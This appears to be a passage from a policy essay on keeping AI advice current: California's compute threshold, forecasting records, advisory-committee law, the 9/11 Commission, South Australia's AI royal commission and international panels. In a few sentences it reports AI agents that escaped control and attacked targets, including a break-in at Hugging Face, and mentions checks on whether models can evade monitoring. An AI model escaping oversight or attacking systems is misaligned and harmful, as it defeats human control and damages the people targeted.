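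Experts warned early about the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued that the relationship between computing and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Newsom's advisers called thresholds imperfect but necessary. They wanted a way to change the threshold over time and to replace compute as the measure if it stopped working.

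California's legislators weakened that last piece of advice. *SB 1047*, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, according to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, the Department of Technology could only offer guidance to the Legislature, so changing the number now takes a new statute.

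By late 2026 the measure had become less reliable. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays an Anthropic researcher's clarification that the figure covers later training as well as the initial run.

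SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic has trained several. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a model below the threshold doesn't need one, however capable it is. Some of the year's most advanced models may therefore have been exempt.

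The statement also undermines an argument made four days earlier by David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI. Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it would burden small developers. He said it was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. The 10²⁷ figure may be right for some companies, but it was at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

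People had expected the threshold to cover too many models. In October 2025 the law firm Orrick suggested, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, that cheaper computing and growing investment could push more and more models over the line. That would happen if developers kept improving models mainly by using more computing, but they also found better methods. If these cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below California's line and barely above Europe's.

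Replacing the measure is difficult too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for research but thinks it makes a poor limit on its own. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his examples. Three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of differences in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

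The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. A limit on loss could also push developers to do more of the later training, which Kaplan says has its own risks. He would combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model. Anthropic has an interest in which measure governments choose, and outsiders can't yet check its computing figures, which is a good reason to make developers report them.

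### Forecasts that missed

An inquiry could try to correct for delay by forecasting where the technology will be when its advice takes effect. Experts have a mixed record at this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, about AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

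One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the participants also underestimated progress on other AI tests, and they probably made the same mistake each time. The rate of progress can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's general index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A panel that had carefully extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

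Other experts have expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped lead to modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would do better than them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after 2021. If an inquiry had followed Hinton's advice, it would have created a shortage of radiologists, even if computers did better than them on tests.

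Informed people still disagreed widely in their 2026 forecasts. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless deliberately slowed. The group had moved its dates later about a year before and has now moved them earlier again. The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

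These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest because they concern different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers years before it outperforms most lawyers, accountants and managers. Companies also make forecasts, and have more at stake. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this prediction and expresses doubt about it. By December 2026 AI had made enormous progress in mathematics and coding, but the forecast covered most disciplines and still had a few months to run.

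An inquiry shouldn't average its members' forecasts of when AI will gain a capability. If half expect it in 2028 and half in 2048, the average is 2038, which none of them expects. A law designed for 2038 would come ten years too late if the first group is right, and might impose needless costs for a decade if the second is. The members would do better to look for measures that make sense under either date, such as incident reporting, before recommending any that depend on one.

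### Ten years of evidence in a forty-year projection

Treasuries have to forecast over much longer periods. Australia's Treasury publishes an Intergenerational Report that projects the economy and the budget about 40 years ahead. In the 2023 edition, it lowered its assumption for annual productivity growth from 1.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, the average of the previous 20 years. Over 40 years, output per hour rises by 81 per cent at the higher rate but 61 per cent at the lower one, which makes a large difference to the taxes a government can expect.

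Adding AI to such a projection means extending short-term evidence over a much longer period. In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next ten years. If Treasury officials added that gain once to the 1.2 per cent path, output per hour would be 68 per cent higher after 40 years. If they assumed the same gain every decade, it would be 91 per cent higher. The estimate gives officials no basis for choosing between the two projections.

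The ten-year estimates vary widely. Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that widespread use of AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16 per cent over a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Goldman's economists assumed that AI would profitably take over a much larger share of tasks than the small share that Acemoglu assumed.

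A treasury has to put some number in its model, and a historical average is a defensible choice when estimates differ this much. It should publish projections side by side for no AI gain, a temporary gain and a lasting gain. Otherwise a minister may quote the central figure as a forecast of what AI will do.

### Keeping advice current

The easiest remedy is to date the evidence. An inquiry can state beside each important finding which systems its members examined and when they last examined them. ALPAC's members dated their samples of machine translation, which they described as output since November 1964. Readers could then see when a claim about what models cannot do rests on tests of a model that its developer has since replaced. Dating the evidence takes a few minutes, but it helps only if officials notice the dates.

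A standing body can also publish updates between its main reports, as the International AI Safety Report has done. This is harder for temporary inquiries because, once they dissolve, their sponsors would have to pay someone to keep the findings current. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a cost estimate reviewed annually can be 13 times too high just before the review. Reviewing it every six months reduces the maximum error to a factor of 3.6. But frequent updates take up the time of the few people qualified to write them, and ministers may stop reading them.

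California's review of its own threshold shows that a fixed timetable can miss important evidence. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department said on its review page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, that it would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. Kaplan made his disclosure six months after that. The department can still take it into account, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but companies and researchers who want to respond to the disclosure may have to wait for the next annual review.

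Governments can instead let events trigger a review. SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the first attacks by escaped AI agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which OpenAI had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes within about two months. In their report, published on 18 November, they proposed mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap AI that improves itself (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

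That was several times as fast as the state's first group of advisers, but it gave four outside experts and a state agency about 60 days to examine powers that would affect a whole industry. The review also began only after AI agents had attacked someone. Any resulting law could still be slow to take effect. New California statutes usually take effect the following January, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that an urgent one needs a two-thirds vote.

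A better trigger would prompt a review before an incident. For instance, a law could require one when any model below the compute threshold matches the test scores of the previous year's best model above it. Regulators could apply such a rule only if developers had to report compute use and test results for models both above and below the threshold. The public currently knows that California's threshold misses some leading models because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

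Every change to a rule creates uncertainty for developers, who plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the case for a fixed, high threshold, which lets most companies see at once that the law doesn't apply to them. California's legislators had similar concerns and told the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply simply and before training, and that outsiders can verify. A test of finished capabilities would track danger more closely, but developers couldn't apply it before training because nobody knows the results until the model exists.

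Legislators can limit the burden of a new threshold by applying it only to training runs that start after they announce it. They could also publish a schedule in advance so that developers can plan for it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2027, a third of that in 2028 and a ninth in 2029. But the schedule would be wrong if methods improved faster or slower than expected, and each reduction would bring in smaller companies. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although it acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

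The European Union's rules are more flexible. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and can apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Commission can therefore correct a bad threshold faster than California can. But a company just below the threshold is less certain which rules will apply to its model, and has to trust the officials who decide.

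An expiry clause is the strongest measure because the rule lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to look at the evidence again. It also helps the rule's opponents, since blocking a renewal is easier than passing a repeal. Legislators can reduce that risk by letting only the training-compute threshold expire, with a regulator's replacement taking effect unless they reject it. A duty to report accidents doesn't depend on how much compute a model took to train, so it needs no expiry date.

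## Rules for commissions and advisory committees

A sponsor that wants sound advice can voluntarily adopt most of the remedies described so far. Legal rules matter when a sponsor doesn't want sound advice, or when inquiry members need documents that the holders don't want to hand over. American law mostly governs who advises the government and whether the public can watch. British and Australian law gives some inquiries the power to compel evidence, but lets ministers decide what those inquiries examine.

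### Balance and openness in the United States

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, partly because it suspected that industries were using advisory committees to influence officials in private. The Act covers most groups that include outsiders and advise the president or a federal agency. Their members' viewpoints must be "fairly balanced", which guards against panels like the Energy Department's Climate Working Group. The government must also make sure that neither the appointing official nor any special interest improperly influences the advice.

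The Act's other main defence is publicity. Committees have to announce their meetings, let the public attend, and release their minutes, drafts and working papers. An outsider who can see what the members are reading may notice a missing study before the committee finishes its report. A federal official must also approve each agenda and attend each meeting, and can adjourn it. This keeps committees accountable, but it gives the sponsor some of the influence the Act is supposed to limit.

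The Act gives advisory committees no power to compel evidence. They can close meetings to protect national security or trade secrets, which will come up often in work on AI. Subcommittees can usually meet in private, as long as the full committee deliberates in public.

The Act doesn't define "fairly balanced", and some judges have refused to enforce the phrase because they saw no standard to apply. In 2020 a judge did enforce it against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. He barred the commission from publishing its report, then a month later allowed publication with a notice that the commission had broken the law. The ruling on the Climate Working Group came after the group had published. Lawsuits under the Act are slow, so a sponsor that ignores the Act will often have its report before a court rules against it.

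### The lawsuit over Eric Schmidt's commission

The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, held no public plenary or working group meetings in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to dismiss its claims under the Freedom of Information Act, and the commission began releasing past records the next month.

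On 1 June 2020, McFadden ruled that the commission had to obey FACA as well as freedom-of-information law. As he explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), freedom-of-information law requires agencies to release existing documents on request, while FACA requires committees to announce meetings and publish records without being asked. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that the commission fell under FACA because its members were not federal employees. EPIC (2020) announced that the commission had scheduled its first public plenary for 20 July.

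By then the commissioners had been meeting for more than a year and had published an interim report. Their final report came out about eight months later, so the public could watch only the last part of their work. When the parties settled in July 2021, EPIC called the case "a great success", according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The case increased public access, but there is little reason to think it made the findings better grounded. Public meetings let people watch a chair who invests in military technology, but they don't remove him from the position. Congress could have avoided the delay by writing into the 2018 statute that FACA applied.

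### Powers to compel evidence

In Britain, it is a crime to ignore an order for evidence from the chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005. In 2023 the Covid inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, demanded Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages. The Cabinet Office argued in court that she had no right to irrelevant material. It lost, because the judges held that she could demand documents that might be relevant and then decide for herself whether they were. In an AI inquiry, a developer allowed to decide what was relevant could leave out its failed safety tests and claim to have complied.

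The Act also bars ministers from appointing anyone with a direct interest in the subject or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably doubt the person's impartiality. If the members can't agree, the report must reflect their disagreement.

Ministers still keep a lot of control. They write the terms of reference and can amend them after consulting the chair. They can restrict public access to evidence and withhold parts of the report in the public interest. They can also end the inquiry early, though they must give Parliament reasons. Lord Saville, the judge who led the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings, said before the Act passed that he would not serve on an inquiry whose evidence a minister could restrict. Some secrecy is needed because some evidence would endanger people, but the chair could make those decisions instead of ministers. The Act already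 gives both of them that power.

The Act applies only to particular events that cause public concern. A minister could use it to investigate a break-in by an AI agent, but probably not to ask how Britain should regulate AI. Its powers are therefore mostly available after something has gone wrong.

Australian royal commissions have similar powers and can also study the future. South Australia used one in 2015 and 2016 to consider whether to expand its nuclear industry. But a commission's deadline can arrive before it can enforce its power to compel evidence. This happened in 2018 to South Australia's royal commission on the management of the Murray–Darling river system. The commissioner, Bret Walker, summoned federal officials, and the federal government asked the High Court to block him. Walker wanted more time so that the court could decide, but the state government refused, and he had to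 report without the officials' testimony.

### Dismissing the advisers

In October 2009 Britain's home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the council that advises the government on illegal drugs. Nutt had argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis, and had criticised ministers for toughening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. Johnson said nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

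Johnson had a point, since ministers need to discuss options with their advisers in confidence. But Nutt was defending the council's published advice, and his comparison of harms was a factual claim that Johnson could have answered. Five other members resigned within weeks. The government then improved matters by publishing principles that protect advisers' freedom to speak and publish. In 2011, though, Parliament dropped a requirement that the council include experts from six named fields. That requirement had given the experts some leverage, because the council could not lawfully do without them.

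On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, and he named eight replacements two days later. One of his reasons was conflicts of interest. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues later found that the share of members reporting conflicts had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024, and he could have removed only the members who had them. His other reason was that the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority. This second reason better explains why he dismissed everyone, but staggered terms exist to stop a new administration from appointing a majority at once.

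In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended 13 of the new appointments and the votes the new committee had taken. He found that Kennedy had probably broken FACA's rule on fair balance. The ruling was preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 former members. FACA restricts whom a minister can appoint but does little to protect an adviser who says something unwelcome.

Legislators could give advisers fixed terms and allow dismissal only for published reasons, such as misconduct or an undisclosed interest. A minister who disagreed with a committee could still reject its advice and explain why, which weakens the objection that voters would be stuck with experts they never chose.

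### The 9/11 Commission

American proposals for an AI commission often cite the 9/11 Commission. Congress created it in November 2002 with ten members, five from each party. The president chose the chair, Democratic leaders chose the vice-chair, and nobody working for the government could serve. The commission could issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, only if the chair and vice-chair agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone.

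Members also had to disclose their finances. The first chair, Henry Kissinger, resigned within three weeks because he did not want to name his consulting clients. His replacement, Thomas Kean, and the vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, had about 80 staff. The commission had 18 months to report, later extended by two, and its budget grew from $3 million to $15 million. All ten members signed the report in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies largely as they advised. Congress had exempted the commission from FACA, but it still held many public hearings.

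The design had weaknesses. Kean and Hamilton wrote that the original budget and deadline had set the commission up to fail. The executive director, Philip Zelikow, had worked on President Bush's transition and written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, whose actions the commission was examining. He recused himself from some of the work, but he still ran the staff who drafted the report. Conflict-of-interest rules can address this problem only if they cover staff as well as members.

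Agreement also had drawbacks. Ernest May, a historian who helped with the report, later conceded that its treatment of both presidents and their advisers was too gentle. Richard Posner, a federal judge, objected that the commission's account of the attacks did not support its main recommendation, a single director over all the intelligence agencies. Whether or not he was right, a unanimous bipartisan report was hard for Congress to question in an election year.

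The 9/11 Commission's most serious weakness was its heavy reliance on CIA summaries of interrogations. The commissioners asked to question the prisoners, but the CIA refused, and they did not press the request. They learned years later that the CIA had filmed some interrogations and destroyed the recordings in 2005. Their subpoena power was of little use for recordings they didn't know existed. An AI commission would have the same difficulty with any safety tests that developers had not told it about.

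An even split between parties may also do less to prevent bias on an AI commission than it did on the 9/11 Commission. Republicans and Democrats had opposing interests in how the 9/11 Commission judged George W. Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton. On AI, both parties could easily appoint people who admire the same companies or fear the same risks.

### South Australia's royal commission

The South Australian premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced a royal commission on AI in August 2026, soon after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. Its three commissioners started on 1 October and have nine months to report, until 1 July 2027. The commission may cost up to A$3 million. It will study what AI means for the state's economy, jobs, schools, regulation and public services, but not data centres.

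Malinauskas said the commission would look at how people use AI (Maguire 2026, *South Australia announces royal commission into AI*). A narrower scope makes sense because the commission has nine months to report and a federal Senate committee was already studying AI and data centres (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues 2026, *Watts on the line*). But the state has largely made up its mind about data centres. In its *Data Centre Strategy*, the South Australian Government promises a new law to speed up their development and lets an official called the Coordinator General take over planning decisions.

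The omission is large. The strategy puts the state's average electricity demand at 1.3 gigawatts and describes a data centre that would use 1 gigawatt, about three-quarters as much. It would cost A$6.8 billion and provide 200 to 300 permanent jobs, or at least A$22 million per job. The government also promises that data centres won't raise household bills. These plans may be good policy, but the commissioners will not have tested them, and ministers should not cite the commissioners' report in support of them.

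The chair, Iain Ross, is a former judge and union official who ran the national workplace tribunal. Kate Pounder led the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, until early 2025. The South Australian Government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) states that she "has worked with OpenAI", but not when or on what. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, is also a general partner at the investment firm AIX Ventures and works for Moonlake AI, as Information Age reported. The state has signed a memorandum with OpenAI on skills, research and investment.

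Two of the three commissioners therefore have past or present ties to an industry that their recommendations could affect, and their sponsor hopes to attract investment from it. This arrangement creates a risk of bias, but it is not evidence that the commissioners are biased, and no such evidence has come to light. Manning understands language models better than almost anyone a state government could appoint, and Ross's career gives him reason to take workers' concerns seriously.

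The drug committees described earlier give a rough idea of how large the risk might be. Suppose a commissioner without industry ties would support a proposal the industry wants 60 per cent of the time, and ties raise that to 66 per cent. If commissioners vote independently, a majority of three without ties would support the proposal 65 per cent of the time. If two of the three have ties, the figure is 70 per cent. The difference is worth reducing, but a pro-industry recommendation would be nearly as likely without the ties, so it would be almost no evidence of bias.

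Better evidence would come from drafts, records of meetings with companies, and any advice that specifically helps OpenAI or AIX's investments. The commissioners could publish these records with a full list of their interests. Recusal is awkward in such a small group because Ross would decide alone if Pounder and Manning both stood aside.

The commissioners can summon witnesses, but the largest AI developers keep most of their records and staff in the United States, where a South Australian summons would be hard to enforce. The commissioners will probably depend on these companies' goodwill. The state has said that it won't delay any AI policy while the commission works. This answers the suspicion that the commission is a way to put off decisions, but it also means ministers may settle some questions before the commissioners have answered them.

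### Proposals for an American commission

In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, called for a bipartisan commission on AI in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published the following month, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued for a committee of lawmakers from both houses. The Center's proposal focuses mainly on AI systems that carry out AI research. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center, so the two calls for a new body are not fully independent.

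The table compares Baird's plan and the usual features of a joint select committee with the 9/11 Commission.

| | 9/11 Commission | Baird's commission | Joint select committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Five from each party, none in government | Members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups, independent experts | Members of both houses |
| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas, with support from both parties | Not specified | Subpoenas, if Congress grants the power |
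| Openness | Public hearings, but exempt from FACA | Not specified | Congress's own rules, because FACA does not apply |
| Conflicts of interest | Financial disclosure | Not specified | Congress's ethics rules |
| Deadline | 18 months, plus two | First report in six months | Congress decides |

Baird's commission would include a wide range of people, among them AI developers, whose membership makes the missing rules more important. Congress would have to give the commission subpoena power and conflict-of-interest rules, and decide whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies, since the Act doesn't cover bodies that advise only Congress.

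The questions Baird wants the commission to answer also leave out how likely or serious the risks are. They cover the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and alliances with other countries. She thinks the companies' own warnings should have ended the debate over whether the government needs to act, because industries "do not typically lobby for their own regulation". But Stigler's theory of capture predicts that established firms will lobby for regulation when it keeps competitors out. The warnings may be sincere and correct, but a commission should be free to examine them.

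Lawmakers on a joint select committee could write a bill and vote for it, and voters could remove them. But such a committee would have to get its expertise from staff and witnesses, and an even party split can lead to deadlock. In 2011 Congress gave six Democrats and six Republicans until late November to agree on a plan to cut the deficit and guaranteed a vote on whatever they proposed, but they failed to agree.

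By early December 2026 Congress did not appear to have created either body. It had tried something similar in 2024, when House leaders picked 12 members from each party for a task force on AI, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*. By February 2025 the task force's Republican leader, Jay Obernolte, was pushing for a House select committee on AI, Axios (2025) reported. In December 2025 House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that Republicans had "abandoned" the task force and announced a commission of House Democrats instead (MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025)). A commission run by one party can develop that party's policies, but the other party has little reason to trust its findings.

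Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Several concern the chipmaker Nvidia, which reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November after pressure from President Trump. Jeffries promised an investigation into "business malfeasance by NVIDIA", which presumes wrongdoing. John Curtis, a Republican senator, asked who in the government had spoken to Nvidia's board and what they had said. An inquiry could answer his question without deciding beforehand who was at fault.

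## International scientific panels on AI

When one government appoints an inquiry, other governments have little reason to trust its findings. A scientific assessment panel is meant to solve this by reporting to many governments at once. AI has two such efforts, the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel. Their designers and critics usually compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has had since 1988 to make and correct mistakes.

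### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments. They elect a bureau of scientists to run each round of reports, and they agree on the outline of every report before anyone writes it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among the nominees. The authors summarise published research and do no studies of their own.

Outside experts review the first draft of each IPCC chapter. Experts and governments then review the second draft, together with a draft summary for policymakers. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author.

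Finally, government delegates meet the authors and try to reach consensus on every sentence of the summary. A government that still disagrees can ask the panel to record its view. The authors can refuse a change that would contradict their chapters, which delegates accept as a whole without editing.

### The glaciers and the year 2035

The chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if warming continued at the same rate. This was badly wrong. A glacier 100 metres thick that loses half a metre a year will last 200 years, and many Himalayan glaciers are thicker than that.

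The cited source was a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's remarks. The passage also contradicted itself. It gave the glaciers' area as about 30,000 square kilometres, then predicted that the area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 by 2035, although the glaciers were supposed to have disappeared by then.

Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. One pointed to research suggesting that some of the region's largest glaciers were growing, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The IPCC kept it anyway. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that found no sign of such a rapid retreat, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

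Line-by-line approval could not have caught the error, because the claim was one paragraph in a volume of nearly 1,000 pages and never appeared in the summary. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency then checked the volume's regional conclusions and found no errors that undermined the main ones. It also found that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects, whereas critics usually complain of excessive caution.

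In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August and judged the process successful overall, but called for a stronger role for review editors, clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised the IPCC's 2007 assessment for assigning high confidence to some vague statements backed by little evidence.

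Over the next two years the IPCC adopted much of this advice. It told authors that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid scientific sources, set up a procedure for correcting errors, and adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy. The council had wanted a new executive committee to include outsiders, but the IPCC filled it with its own office-holders. The rule about magazines would not have stopped the glacier error by itself, because the IPCC report cited WWF and not the magazine, so someone would still have had to trace the date back to its source.

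### Do governments make the findings too cautious?

If each of the 195 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to any given sentence, about 86 per cent of sentences would meet at least one objection (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵). Oil exporters and small island states object to different things, so the likelier result is a vague sentence that both can accept. Such a sentence is not necessarily cautious, although critics infer that only the weakest statements can survive the process.

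The authors' power to refuse changes is also limited, because they can stop governments from adding false statements but not from removing true ones. In 2014 delegates cut material from the summary of a report on reducing emissions, including figures that showed how emissions had grown in countries at different income levels. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led one of the chapters, complained that the summary for policymakers was turning into a summary by policymakers. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

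Such deletions are exceptions. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of several summaries with the approved versions and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, by 17 to 53 per cent. Text shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive or delegates could not agree, which is where a minister most needs to know what the scientists wrote.

Scientists can also be too cautious without pressure from governments. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. For example, the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice flow would speed up, because the panel's scientists did not think anyone could estimate it yet. A panel whose reports did not need government approval could make the same choice.

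Approval also has a benefit, because a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later as the work of activists. The charge of excessive caution is therefore only partly right, and the larger problems are omissions and delay. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. A body that reported on AI at that speed would describe systems no longer in use. Oweke also notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

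### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI and gave most of the control over it to Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. He chaired the first full edition, published in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. It has more than 30 writers, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

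More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on the draft. The advisers give only technical feedback, and no government approves the text. The report lists China among these countries but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions.

Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also reviewed the draft, as did about 30 groups listed as civil society in the report. One of these groups, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and name the reviewers, but they don't publish the comments, so outsiders can't see whether a company asked for a change or got one. The IPCC has shown that publishing comments and replies is practical even when there are tens of thousands.

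The secretariat, which organises the work, draws its staff partly from Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a ministry with its own AI policies, and partly from Mila, a research institute founded by Bengio, the chair. The report states that the writers had full discretion over its content. No evidence to the contrary has come to light, but readers have to take this on trust.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They explain the change and refer readers to the UN panel for broader concerns. A minister who cites the second edition as an account of "the risks of AI" would be mistaking its chosen scope for a finding about which risks matter.

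The team has a single chair, but its members disagree about AI risk and regulation. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides on how much proof AI rules need, both belong to the writing group. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings.

The summary mostly handles disagreement by describing a range of possibilities. For example, it states that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but it doesn't show a minister how many of the writers expect each outcome. The disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer. The writers could have included a short table of their individual estimates.

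The report is published more often than the IPCC's. Between the two editions, the team also published updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. Even so, the February 2026 edition stated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, far shorter than the day-long tasks they were often finishing by December. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

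### The UN panel and its missing rules

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. All three also provide staff for the panel's secretariat.

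The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the forty members on 12 February 2026. The UN record shows 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and objected to the UN dictating how AI is governed, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

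The panel can't dictate anything, because its mandate is to summarise research on non-military AI without recommending policy. But the American worry has some basis, since the same resolution set up a forum where governments discuss AI rules and hear the panel's findings. The objection also matters in practice because most of the leading developers are American and the panel can't make them hand over evidence.

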